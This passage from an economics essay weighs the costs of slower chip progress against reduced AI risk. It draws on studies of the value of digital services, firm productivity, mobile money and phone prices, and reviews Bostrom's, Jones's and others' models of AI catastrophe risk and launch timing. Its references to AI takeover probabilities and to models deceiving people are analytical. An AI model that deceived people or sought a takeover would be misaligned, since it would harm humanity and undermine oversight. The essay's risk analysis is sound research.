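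The amounts also look too high. They total more than $32,000, about a typical American's income that year. The blog post *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) calls the figure for search engines hard to believe. People can ask for more money to give something up than they could pay to keep it, and nobody had to act on these answers.

A further problem is that each person imagined losing a service that everyone else kept. An office worker without email might lose their job, but if nobody had email, offices would use telephones and letters. In the researchers' laboratory experiment with European students, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only €0.18 to give up Skype, which can do much the same things. Students said they needed WhatsApp to keep in touch with friends, family and classmates, who were all using it.

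*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study of 39,717 Facebook users in 13 mostly rich countries. The researchers made users real offers of $5 to $100 to go without Facebook for a month. About 81% of users refused $5, and 24% refused $100. The median value of a month of Facebook was $31, and country medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. People also picked the best and worst options from short lists of apps and sums of money, which let the researchers value nine other services relative to Facebook, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp. They estimated that all ten were worth $2.52 trillion a year, or about 6% of the countries' combined GDP.

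About half of that, $1.29 trillion, is in the United States, or roughly $5,000 per adult. So ten services together, including the most popular search engine, are worth less than a third of what the earlier survey found for search engines alone. The lower figure seems more believable because it starts from real offers, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The eight researchers multiplied a month's value by 12 to get a year's, and five of them worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the study. They also used median values, which can be far below the average when a few people value a service very highly. For example, in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found an average value of $124.50 a month for AI chatbots and a median of $11.40.

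The 13-country study also suggests that poorer people have more to lose relative to their incomes. Within a country, users in poorer and richer areas valued Facebook at about the same dollar amount. Across countries, the value of the ten services as a share of income was about two percentage points higher for each $10,000 less in GDP per person. This relationship is weaker when countries are weighted equally rather than by number of users.

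### What faster chips do for firms

Measuring how much computers help firms is hard because successful firms also buy more computers. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, avoided this problem by studying what happened when clock speeds stopped rising. In 2002 Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz. In 2004 it abandoned plans for a 4-gigahertz chip, and in 2005 it began selling chips with two processors. Firms whose software could divide its work between processors kept getting faster programs with each new chip, while other firms gained much less. Few firms had chosen their software for this ability, so the change divided them almost at random.

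MIT's summary of the research, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reports that firms whose software didn't suit later chips benefited much less from them. The detailed figures come from a preliminary draft, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, in which Thompson followed Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007. He asked about 300 computer scientists how well different types of program could divide their work, and about a fifth replied. He then averaged the ratings of the programs each firm used.

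Before 2005, firms with high and low ratings had similar productivity. Afterwards, a firm rated one standard deviation above the average, higher than about five firms in six, increased its productivity by an extra 0.75 percentage points a year. When Thompson ran the same test on 2002, before the change, he found no effect. Most of the result remained when he compared firms only with others in their own industry.

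An effect of 0.75 points a year looks large. Firms spent about 4% of their revenue on information technology, and the yearly improvement in processor performance fell by 30 points, from 52% to 22%. Even if firms had spent all of that 4% on processing speed, a firm whose software got no benefit from extra processors would have lost 30% of 4%, or 1.2 points a year, under standard accounting. The gap between typical firms should be much smaller. The estimate can still be right if computers are worth more to firms than they cost, and there is some evidence that they are.

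The loss may also have been temporary. The film studio DreamWorks began rewriting its animation software in 2008 and made it 70% faster. Some of the gains may have come from taking customers from competitors, which would leave the economy as a whole no better off. Thompson's result is therefore good evidence that slower computers hurt firms, but it doesn't show how much a general slowdown would reduce output.

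### Weather, proteins and oil

Some work depends on computing more directly. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of the computing used for weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 49 to 94% of the differences in performance.

In each field, performance rose by roughly the same amount every time computing power grew tenfold. If that amount is $b$ and computing power doubles every $D$ years, then

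$$\text{gain per year} = \frac{0.301\, b}{D}$$

because a doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Doubling $D$ therefore halves the yearly gain, unless someone pays for more computers.

Each tenfold increase in computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. Over ten years, forecasts improve by half a degree if computing power doubles every two years, and by a quarter of a degree if it doubles every four. Even a quarter of a degree could matter, because Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy. For computer predictions of the shapes proteins fold into, the same slowdown cuts the ten-year gain from 10 points to 5 on a 100-point scale of accuracy.

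In BP's oil exploration, a tenfold increase in computing went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that found oil. But the easy wells run out, which lowers this success rate by 14 points a year, so BP would have to more than double its computing every year to keep the rate steady. On a constant budget, chips that double in performance every two years offset 6.5 of the 14 points, and chips that double every four years offset only 3.2. Each onshore well costs about $5 million to $8 million, so a lower success rate is expensive. The pattern can't continue for long, though, because a success rate has to stay between zero and 100%.

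These results probably overstate how much of the progress came from hardware, because algorithms improved over the same years as computing power. In protein folding, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a leap in accuracy in 2020 that came mainly from a new method, although the method needed AI chips. With slower chips, the leap might have come later or been smaller, but researchers wouldn't necessarily have had to wait for the old trend to reach the same accuracy.

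### Mobile money in Kenya

People in poor countries have gained a lot from phones that few people in rich countries would now buy. In 2007 a Kenyan phone company launched M-PESA, which lets people store money on their phones and send it by text message. Users deposit and withdraw cash through local agents, usually small shops. By 2016, 96% of Kenyan households had at least one member who used mobile money.

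Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, surveyed households in Kenya five times between 2008 and 2014. They compared places where many mobile money agents had opened between 2008 and 2010 with places where few had. In households headed by women, an increase from zero to six agents within a kilometre was associated with about 18.5% higher spending per person. Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty (less than $1.25 a day), and that 185,000 women had taken up business or retail as their main work. Mobile money also let families save more easily and get help from distant relatives more quickly when something went wrong.

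The evidence has weaknesses. Outside Nairobi, the researchers lost track of 35% of the households over six years, and they stopped surveying Nairobi after 2011. Phenomenal World's *Eye Machine* describes a critique by Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, who argue that the study ignored the many small businesses that closed. A woman who opens a shop may take customers from the shop next door. The critique casts more doubt on the benefits to whole communities than on the usefulness of sending money cheaply.

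M-PESA needed only a basic phone that could send texts. Such phones cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1990s, but by 2007 they were cheap enough for many poor Kenyans. If chips had improved more slowly for decades, Kenyans would have had to wait longer for phones they could afford, even though the service was technically possible. A slowdown that starts in 2027 would leave basic phones affordable, but good smartphones would take longer to become as cheap.

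### Two shortages

Recent chip shortages show on a small scale what tighter supply is like. They resemble a limit on the number of chips more than a slowdown in improvement, because designs kept getting better while buyers struggled to get enough chips.

The 2020–22 chip shortage began when carmakers cancelled orders at the start of the pandemic. People working from home then bought more computers, and chipmakers sold their capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. A fire at a Japanese chip factory and a winter storm in Texas worsened the shortage. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales. American used-car prices rose about 40% in the year to January 2022.

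A car at the time contained perhaps $500 worth of chips, many of them old designs that cost a few dollars each. The lost sales were therefore around 50 times the value of the chips in the cars that weren't built. The economic loss was smaller, since carmakers also saved the cost of building those cars. A sudden shortage is expensive because a factory can't finish a car with one part missing. If chips instead improve more slowly, and everyone knows it in advance, carmakers can keep using the existing ones.

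The current memory shortage has a different cause, which is the huge demand from AI data centres. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes Supply* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI orders take about half of the available capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from working memory was 369% higher than a year earlier, though shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge*. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

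As a result, people are buying fewer phones and paying more for them. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports that shipments in the same quarter were 20% lower than a year before and the lowest for a third quarter since 2012. In December, IDC forecast that shipments would fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, while the average price would rise 16.5% in 2027 to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). On those figures, buyers in 2027 would spend about 2% more than in 2026 and get 137 million fewer phones.

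The example of the three buyers can be scaled up to estimate the loss to all phone buyers. Multiplying the rise in the average price, about $97, by the average number of phones sold in the two years, a little over a billion, gives a loss of about $100 billion in consumer surplus in 2027. This is approximate, because the average price also rises when cheap models disappear. Much of the money goes to memory makers as profit, so the world as a whole loses less than phone buyers do. If chips improved more slowly, however, making a phone with the same abilities would take more silicon, machinery and electricity, and nobody would receive that extra cost as profit.

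Rising memory prices affect the cheapest phones most. Manufacturers have been dropping mid-range and low-end models, as Wang (2026) describes in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*. This leaves fewer choices for a family that needs a first smartphone. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*, quotes an IDC analyst who said in February that phones costing under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical". That forecast may be too pessimistic if memory prices fall again, but IDC doesn't expect that before late 2028.

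For now, rapid growth in AI is making phones more expensive by adding to the memory shortage. A limit on AI chips alone would ease that pressure on prices, so people may not have to choose between slower AI and better phones. A slowdown in all chipmaking, however, would make good phones more expensive for as long as it lasted.

### When people would be better off without a product

So far, everything people are willing to pay for has counted as a benefit. Experiments on social media show why that can be wrong.

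Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users about $102 to leave the site for four weeks and compared them with similar users who stayed. Those who left gained about an hour a day, spent more time with friends and family, and knew less about the news. They also reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of happiness. Several weeks later, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. If people ask for $100 to give something up and then feel better without it, the $100 is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

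Habit is part of the explanation. In a later experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Allcott and two other economists let people set limits on their own phone use and paid some of them to cut down. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. On that estimate, people would keep most of their use even with perfect self-control.

Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet on their smartphones for two weeks, though they could still call, text and use a computer. Many didn't keep the block in place for the full two weeks. On average, participants' attention, mental health and happiness improved, and 91% improved on at least one of the three. The 91% figure is weak evidence, because if each score were equally likely to go up or down by chance, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one. The average gains are better evidence, though people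 who volunteer for such a study may be those with the most to gain.

A study of more than 1,000 American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues raises the most awkward problem for surveys of consumer surplus. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the app for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave together. For Instagram the sums were $47 and $10. Many students apparently used the apps because their friends did and would have preferred that nobody used them. Adding up what each person would accept to quit alone counts these apps as a large benefit, even if most users would be glad if the apps disappeared.

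This is a serious objection to survey estimates of social media's value, but it applies much less to maps, search or sending money. It is also unclear how much a slowdown in chip progress would reduce the harm from social media. People used Facebook on computers before they had smartphones, and a slowdown that starts in 2027 would leave TikTok running. It might delay future products that people would regret, along with others they would be glad to have. Governments that want to reduce the harm from social media can regulate it directly, without making hospital scanners and weather forecasts worse.

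In the 13-country study, Facebook accounted for about a tenth of the ten services' total value, and TikTok, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat each ranked lower. So even if all five were worthless to their users, at least half of the $2.52 trillion would probably remain.

### A rough annual cost

These studies allow a very rough estimate of what ordinary computing would lose each year if chips fell behind schedule. It leaves out the value of future AI, and it rests on these assumptions:

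- *Consumers.* Free digital services grew from almost nothing to 6% of GDP in about 25 years, which is 0.24% of GDP a year. Better chips account for half of that growth, or 0.12%, and software and networks for the other half.
- *Firms.* Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a finding that information technology accounted for over a third of American productivity growth since 1974, which is about 0.6 percentage points a year. Chips again get half the credit, or 0.3 points. In the middle case, the world as a whole gains half as much as the United States.
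- *The world economy.* Output stays at about $120 trillion a year, and people in other countries value digital services at the same share of income as those in the 13 countries.

The low case counts only consumers and treats social media as worthless. The high case assumes that firms everywhere gain as much as American ones. If chips improve half as fast from the start of 2027, they fall another six months each year behind where they would otherwise have been.

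| Case | Cost of a year's progress, as a share of world output | Annual loss in 2029, one year behind | Annual loss in 2031, two years behind | Annual loss in 2035, four years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06% | $70 billion | $140 billion | $290 billion |
| Middle | 0.27% | $320 billion | $650 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| High | 0.42% | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

In the middle case, the annual loss in 2035 is about 1% of world output, or roughly $150 per person. The losses from 2027 to 2035 total about $5 trillion. The low and high cases differ sevenfold, and the real uncertainty is greater because nobody knows whether the next decade of ordinary computing will be as useful as the last few. Phones may already be good enough for most purposes, which would make the loss smaller. Programmers could also offset some of the loss by writing more efficient software.

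Phone prices offer a partial check. In the first iPhone, chips made up about a sixth of the retail price. By Flamm's estimate, the cost of making a transistor historically fell by 20 to 30% a year, so a one-year delay would have made the chips 25 to 43% dearer than they would otherwise have been. On a $585 phone, that adds $24 to $41. For 1.09 billion phones a year, it comes to $26 billion to $45 billion, which is a plausible part of a total of $320 billion. (Transistor costs have fallen more slowly in recent years, so the figure today would be lower.)

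### Goods that come late and goods that never come

The table counts only the cost of delay. If a new product would be worth $100 billion a year, people lose $400 billion if it arrives four years late, but $100 billion every year if it never arrives. Someone with 50 years left to live who gets a product four years late misses 8% of the time they could have used it.

Some of what people miss in those four years can't be made up later. A better forecast in 2035 doesn't help a town that a storm hit in 2031, and a cheaper laptop comes too late for a child who has already left school. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 240 million would die during a four-year delay and never get the delayed products.

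Other goods might never arrive for anyone. Chipmakers pay for each new generation with sales of the last, and Flamm notes that cheaper computers also make it cheaper to design better chips. If a slowdown cut sales enough, companies might stop developing generations that would have been worthwhile at the old pace. A short interruption is less likely to stop development. After the Thai floods, disk makers returned to nearly their old rate of improvement but never caught up with the earlier trend. If phones followed the same pattern after a one-year interruption, every later model would arrive a year late. In the middle case, people would lose about $320 billion a year for as long as phones and other computers kept improving.

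## What slower AI would cost, and when the delay would be worth it

In the middle case above, slower chips would cost users of ordinary computing about $5 trillion by 2035 and would probably set frontier AI back by one to two years. People would disagree about whether that delay is good, since some fear advanced AI and others hope it will cure their illnesses.

### What AI delivers now, and what people expect of it

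AI's most striking results so far are in mathematics and science, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Results like these can take a long time to help anyone outside research.

The evidence from workplaces is narrower. Erik Brynjolfsson and two other economists studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an early AI assistant let them solve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Today's systems can do far more, but nobody has cleanly separated AI's effect on national productivity from other influences. Consumers already get a lot of value from chatbots, though the wide gap between the average and median valuations described earlier suggests that a minority of people get most of it.

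A slowdown that started in 2027 would leave all of this in place but delay improvements that nobody has seen yet, so any estimate of what would be lost depends on forecasts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. He runs a company that sells AI, but he makes the forecast in an essay that calls for slower progress. He also knows the harm that delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

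Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that AI just short of human level would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. A year's delay in AI could still add another year to that wait.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a delay of $T$ years costs people $B$ a year in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy $L$. The delay is worth it if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than

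$$\Delta P = \frac{B \times T}{L}$$

This comparison counts only people alive now. If AI would have prevented 30 million deaths during a one-year delay, and each of those people had 20 more years to live, the delay would lose 600 million years of life. A catastrophe that killed 8 billion people with 40 years left each would lose 320 billion. To save as many years of life as it loses, the delay would have to cut the risk of that catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 530.

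Thirty million is about half of all the deaths in a year, so the example already assumes very large medical benefits from AI, but it leaves out every other benefit. If AI also made everyone's life 10% better, a year's delay would lose the equivalent of another 800 million years of life, and the required cut would be about 0.4 points.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay, in years of life | Loss in a catastrophe | Required cut in risk |
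|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifespans, AI prevents half of deaths | 0.6 billion | 320 billion | 0.19 points |
| Ordinary lifespans, AI prevents all deaths | 1.2 billion | 320 billion | 0.38 points |
| Lifespans of 1,400 years, AI prevents all deaths | 84 billion | 11,200 billion | 0.75 points |
| As in the top row, plus future generations for 10,000 years | 0.6 billion | 80,000 billion | 0.0008 points |

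Very long lifespans change the required cut in risk less than one might expect, because they greatly increase the loss both from each death during the delay and from a catastrophe. Once everyone can expect the same long life, its length cancels out and the required cut is just the share of people who die each year. (Counting 1,400-year lives for the delay but ordinary ones for the catastrophe would wrongly give 26 points.) Future generations matter much more. Counting ten thousand years of them, with 8 billion people alive at any time, divides the required cut by 250.

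These thresholds are harder to reach if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, and a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. If the initial risk is 10%, the year's delay must remove about a fiftieth of it to pass the test in the top row, and about a thirteenth to pass in the third. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the delay must remove more than a third of it to pass in the top row, and can't pass in the third even by removing all of it.

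The rule also applies to losses from worse phones and laptops. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses estimates in which a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to the average American. If that held everywhere, and people consumed three quarters of the world's $120 trillion output, the remaining lives of everyone alive would be worth about $22,000 trillion. A cut of 0.02 points would then justify a loss of $5 trillion. People in poorer countries may put a lower value on a year of life relative to their consumption, but even if it were worth just one year's consumption, the cut would need to be only 0.14 points. So if AI's medical benefits would be anywhere near as large as promised, slower chips would probably do more harm by delaying AI than by making phones and laptops worse.

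### How long to wait for safer AI

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave reasons to want slower hardware, but in his 2026 paper he mostly argues against long delays. The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which a policy is judged by its effects on people who already exist or will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. He had already noted in 2014 that this view favours speed, as *Superintelligence 27* records.

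Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI succeeded, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching at a risk $x$ of killing everyone raises average life expectancy when $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which means when the risk is below 97%.

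That figure depends heavily on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%.

In practice people could also launch later. Suppose the risk today is $p_0$ and safety research cuts it at a steady rate $r$. If the yearly death rate is $m_0$ before a successful launch and $m_1$ afterwards, Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

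$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no time at all if this is negative. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait only eight months. (The 3% discount rate would make it 2.6 years.) Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, because researchers either finish quickly or achieve too little to be worth waiting for.

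Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 years left, he sets the death rate at a constant 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. Using 0.76% instead raises the recommended wait from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the correction is still large.

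Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers become able to build human-level AI, when researchers can study the real system. So he favours reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full release. If he is right, a general slowdown in chips would add much of its extra time before that point, when researchers can make least use of it.

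*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has annoyed people who want AI to slow down. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy expects people to quote its surgery comparison to argue for acceleration and forget the caveats. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics.

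### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the opposite, impersonal view, which counts the welfare of all possible future people. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle a vast region of space and support an enormous number of happy lives. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, so the impersonal view might seem to favour haste even more strongly.

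"Astronomical Waste" argues for putting safety ahead of speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. A year's delay would lose perhaps a billionth of the future's potential value, while a catastrophe would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

The argument shows how much reducing the risk would be worth, but not that a delay would reduce it. It is also misleading about how long to wait, because humanity could not expect to survive every other danger during a ten-million-year pause. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs AI risk against the other dangers that build up during a delay. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would reduce AI risk by no more than the other dangers would add in that year. Binder was surprised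 by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The next table applies the same reasoning to both views. The last column leaves out individual deaths and uses a 0.1% yearly chance that other dangers end humanity, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| AI risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Wait with Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Wait with the actual death rate (0.76%) | Wait if only extinction matters |
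|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | 16 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |

The views differ because they count different losses during the wait. On a person-affecting view, the main loss is the tens of millions of people who die each year before the cure arrives. On the impersonal view, those deaths are still bad, but they are a tiny loss compared with the value of the whole future, and people born later will get the cure anyway. Grace suspects that some people favour speed partly because they don't want their own generation to die just before the benefits arrive. The two views differ most when safety research is slow, and very little when AI is very dangerous and safety research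 is fast.

People who share the person-affecting view can also disagree about when to launch. An 80-year-old or someone with a terminal illness has little to gain from a safer launch in 2045, while a healthy child could live to benefit from it. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off, who tend to be sicker and to die sooner, makes the best launch date earlier.

Governments can act without first settling how much future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the case from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democracy can't adopt as policy. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion. On the usual estimates, avoiding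 a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, so spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Both papers support spending more on safety, but delaying AI is only one way to do that.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The promised benefits of AI include higher incomes as well as longer lives. Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth, and finds that the answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

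In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years. That would carry a one-in-three risk of extinction and make them 55 times as rich if they survived. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, they shouldn't use it at all. Jones made up both risk figures, so the result mainly shows how much the best choice depends on them.

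Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than in the doubling case, where a number called $\gamma$ equals 1. A higher $\gamma$ means that people care less about getting richer. If $\gamma = 2$, someone with average American consumption already has six sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of money could bring. Infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that value anyway. In Jones's second model, where the whole risk comes at once, the highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 in 14, or about 7%, even for infinite consumption.

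| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows why medical forecasts matter so much. Longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, so a halved death rate can justify a risk that no amount of money could. An impersonal view, which counts future generations, doesn't always favour caution. If Jones nearly stops discounting the future, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption at $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, that risk rises to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

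The 91% figure deserves little weight because it depends on a constant birth rate and almost no discounting. Under those assumptions, fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and that growth outweighs everything else. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

A more practical weakness of Jones's models is that people either use the AI or don't, with no option to wait. A 5% risk that passes his test still isn't worth taking now if researchers could cut it to 1% in two years. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best until the risk stops falling. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a 2024 forum post, Tom Houlden added safety pauses to the model. He later found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is best. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds cases in which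 people would prefer never to develop AI that can replace human labour.

### When faster progress could be safer

A delay also keeps people exposed to dangers that better technology might remove. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people worried about humanity's survival should therefore often welcome faster technological progress.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. Passing through it in 10 years would lower the total to about 10%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

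In one of the paper's examples, the yearly risk starts at 0.1%, and skipping ten years of it raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. In such a world, each year of delay would add about 0.07 points of risk, which is more than enough to matter on an impersonal view.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the dangerous stage to end. Rich people gain little from more consumption and have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise with technology at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries.

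All this changes if the danger is mostly step risk, which comes with each new advance. Let $\zeta$ measure how strongly the yearly danger rises with speed. Moving faster also shortens the journey, so

$$\text{total danger} \propto \text{speed}^{\,\zeta-1}$$

If speed has no effect on the yearly danger, $\zeta$ is 0 and doubling the speed halves the total danger. If each step is equally dangerous at any speed, $\zeta$ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total. If going faster makes each step more dangerous, $\zeta$ is above 1, and at $\zeta = 2$ doubling the speed doubles the total. Nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI, but someone who thinks that competing labs skip tests, or that safety researchers can't keep up, should expect it to be above 1.

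The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that delaying the tools for engineering viruses while speeding up vaccines could be much safer than changing the pace of everything. They don't refute Bostrom's older case for slowing dangerous technologies selectively. Slowing chips falls between selective delay and slowing everything, because it would hold back AI along with a good deal of vaccine research and weather forecasting.

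Their optimism about rich societies is the weakest step in the argument. In a discussion on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an early draft that countries build dangerous technology because they fear losing to rivals, and that wealth doesn't remove the fear. This seems right for AI, since two of the world's richest and most powerful countries lead the race. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Summary: High risk, low reward* that the main risks come from technology rather than consumption. The 2024 version answers him by making the danger depend directly on technology, but still relies on governments choosing sensible policies.

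A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), is more moderate. It concludes that the safest rate of technological progress is typically above zero and may easily be high. Going slower than that rate sacrifices both prosperity and safety. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show whether AI is now moving faster than the safest rate.

### What people would do with the extra time

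A delay lowers AI risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act independently or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

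In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. Gan didn't measure that rate, but chose it to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. To keep the danger of the final model below about 5% a month, researchers would have to halve it almost six times, which would take 17 months even if a lab put all its computing into safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the target without delaying AI by more than a year.

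Under one of Gan's policies, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes its original pace while still devoting all its spare computing to safety. In the scenario, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, 7.5 months of it can be enough to meet the target, at a cost of 4.1%. These losses are small for such a large fall in risk. But the policy works only because the lab's computing power keeps growing while it waits, and slower chips would leave less computing for safety.

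Bostrom warns that a pause might push AI work into military programmes or less careful countries, or come so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Meanwhile, people could use existing AI to make biological weapons or start wars, which more advanced AI might have helped to prevent. If these dangers grew during a year of delay and safety researchers learned little, the total risk would rise, and the delay would not be worthwhile however much we valued future generations.

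Since nobody knows how useful a delay will be, the right speed may have to change as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish between learning about a technology by using it and learning by waiting. Using it teaches people more about its effects but may do harm they can't undo, while waiting postpones the benefits. They prove that, when a regulator doesn't know what a company has learned privately, the best guarantee against the worst case is a limit on how fast the company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit. Slowing chip improvement would be a poor substitute because chipmaking takes years to speed up or slow down, while news about AI can arrive in a week.

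## Slowing frontier AI while leaving other computing alone

Governments and AI companies could limit what the most advanced developers do with their chips, without restricting the chips themselves. Such limits can take effect within weeks and need not make phones or hospital scanners worse. But the limits are hard to sustain while chips and algorithms keep improving.

### A fixed cap on computation

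In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard caps of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second for running one. The second cap is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. These limits would barely affect ordinary computing. A phone chip that does $10^{13}$ operations a second would need about three million years to reach the training cap.

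The training limit already looks too loose. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many took far less. Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of those models, since each used at most a tenth of the permitted compute.

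Better algorithms let a developer achieve more under a fixed cap, and cheaper chips let more developers reach the cap. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $10^{27}$ operations cost about $1.4 billion. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that price-performance grows by 49% a year, or by 22% in the last column, where hardware improves half as fast.

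| Years after the cap starts | Effective compute of the largest legal run | Cost of matching today's largest legal run | The same, with slower hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | 3× | $310 million | $380 million |
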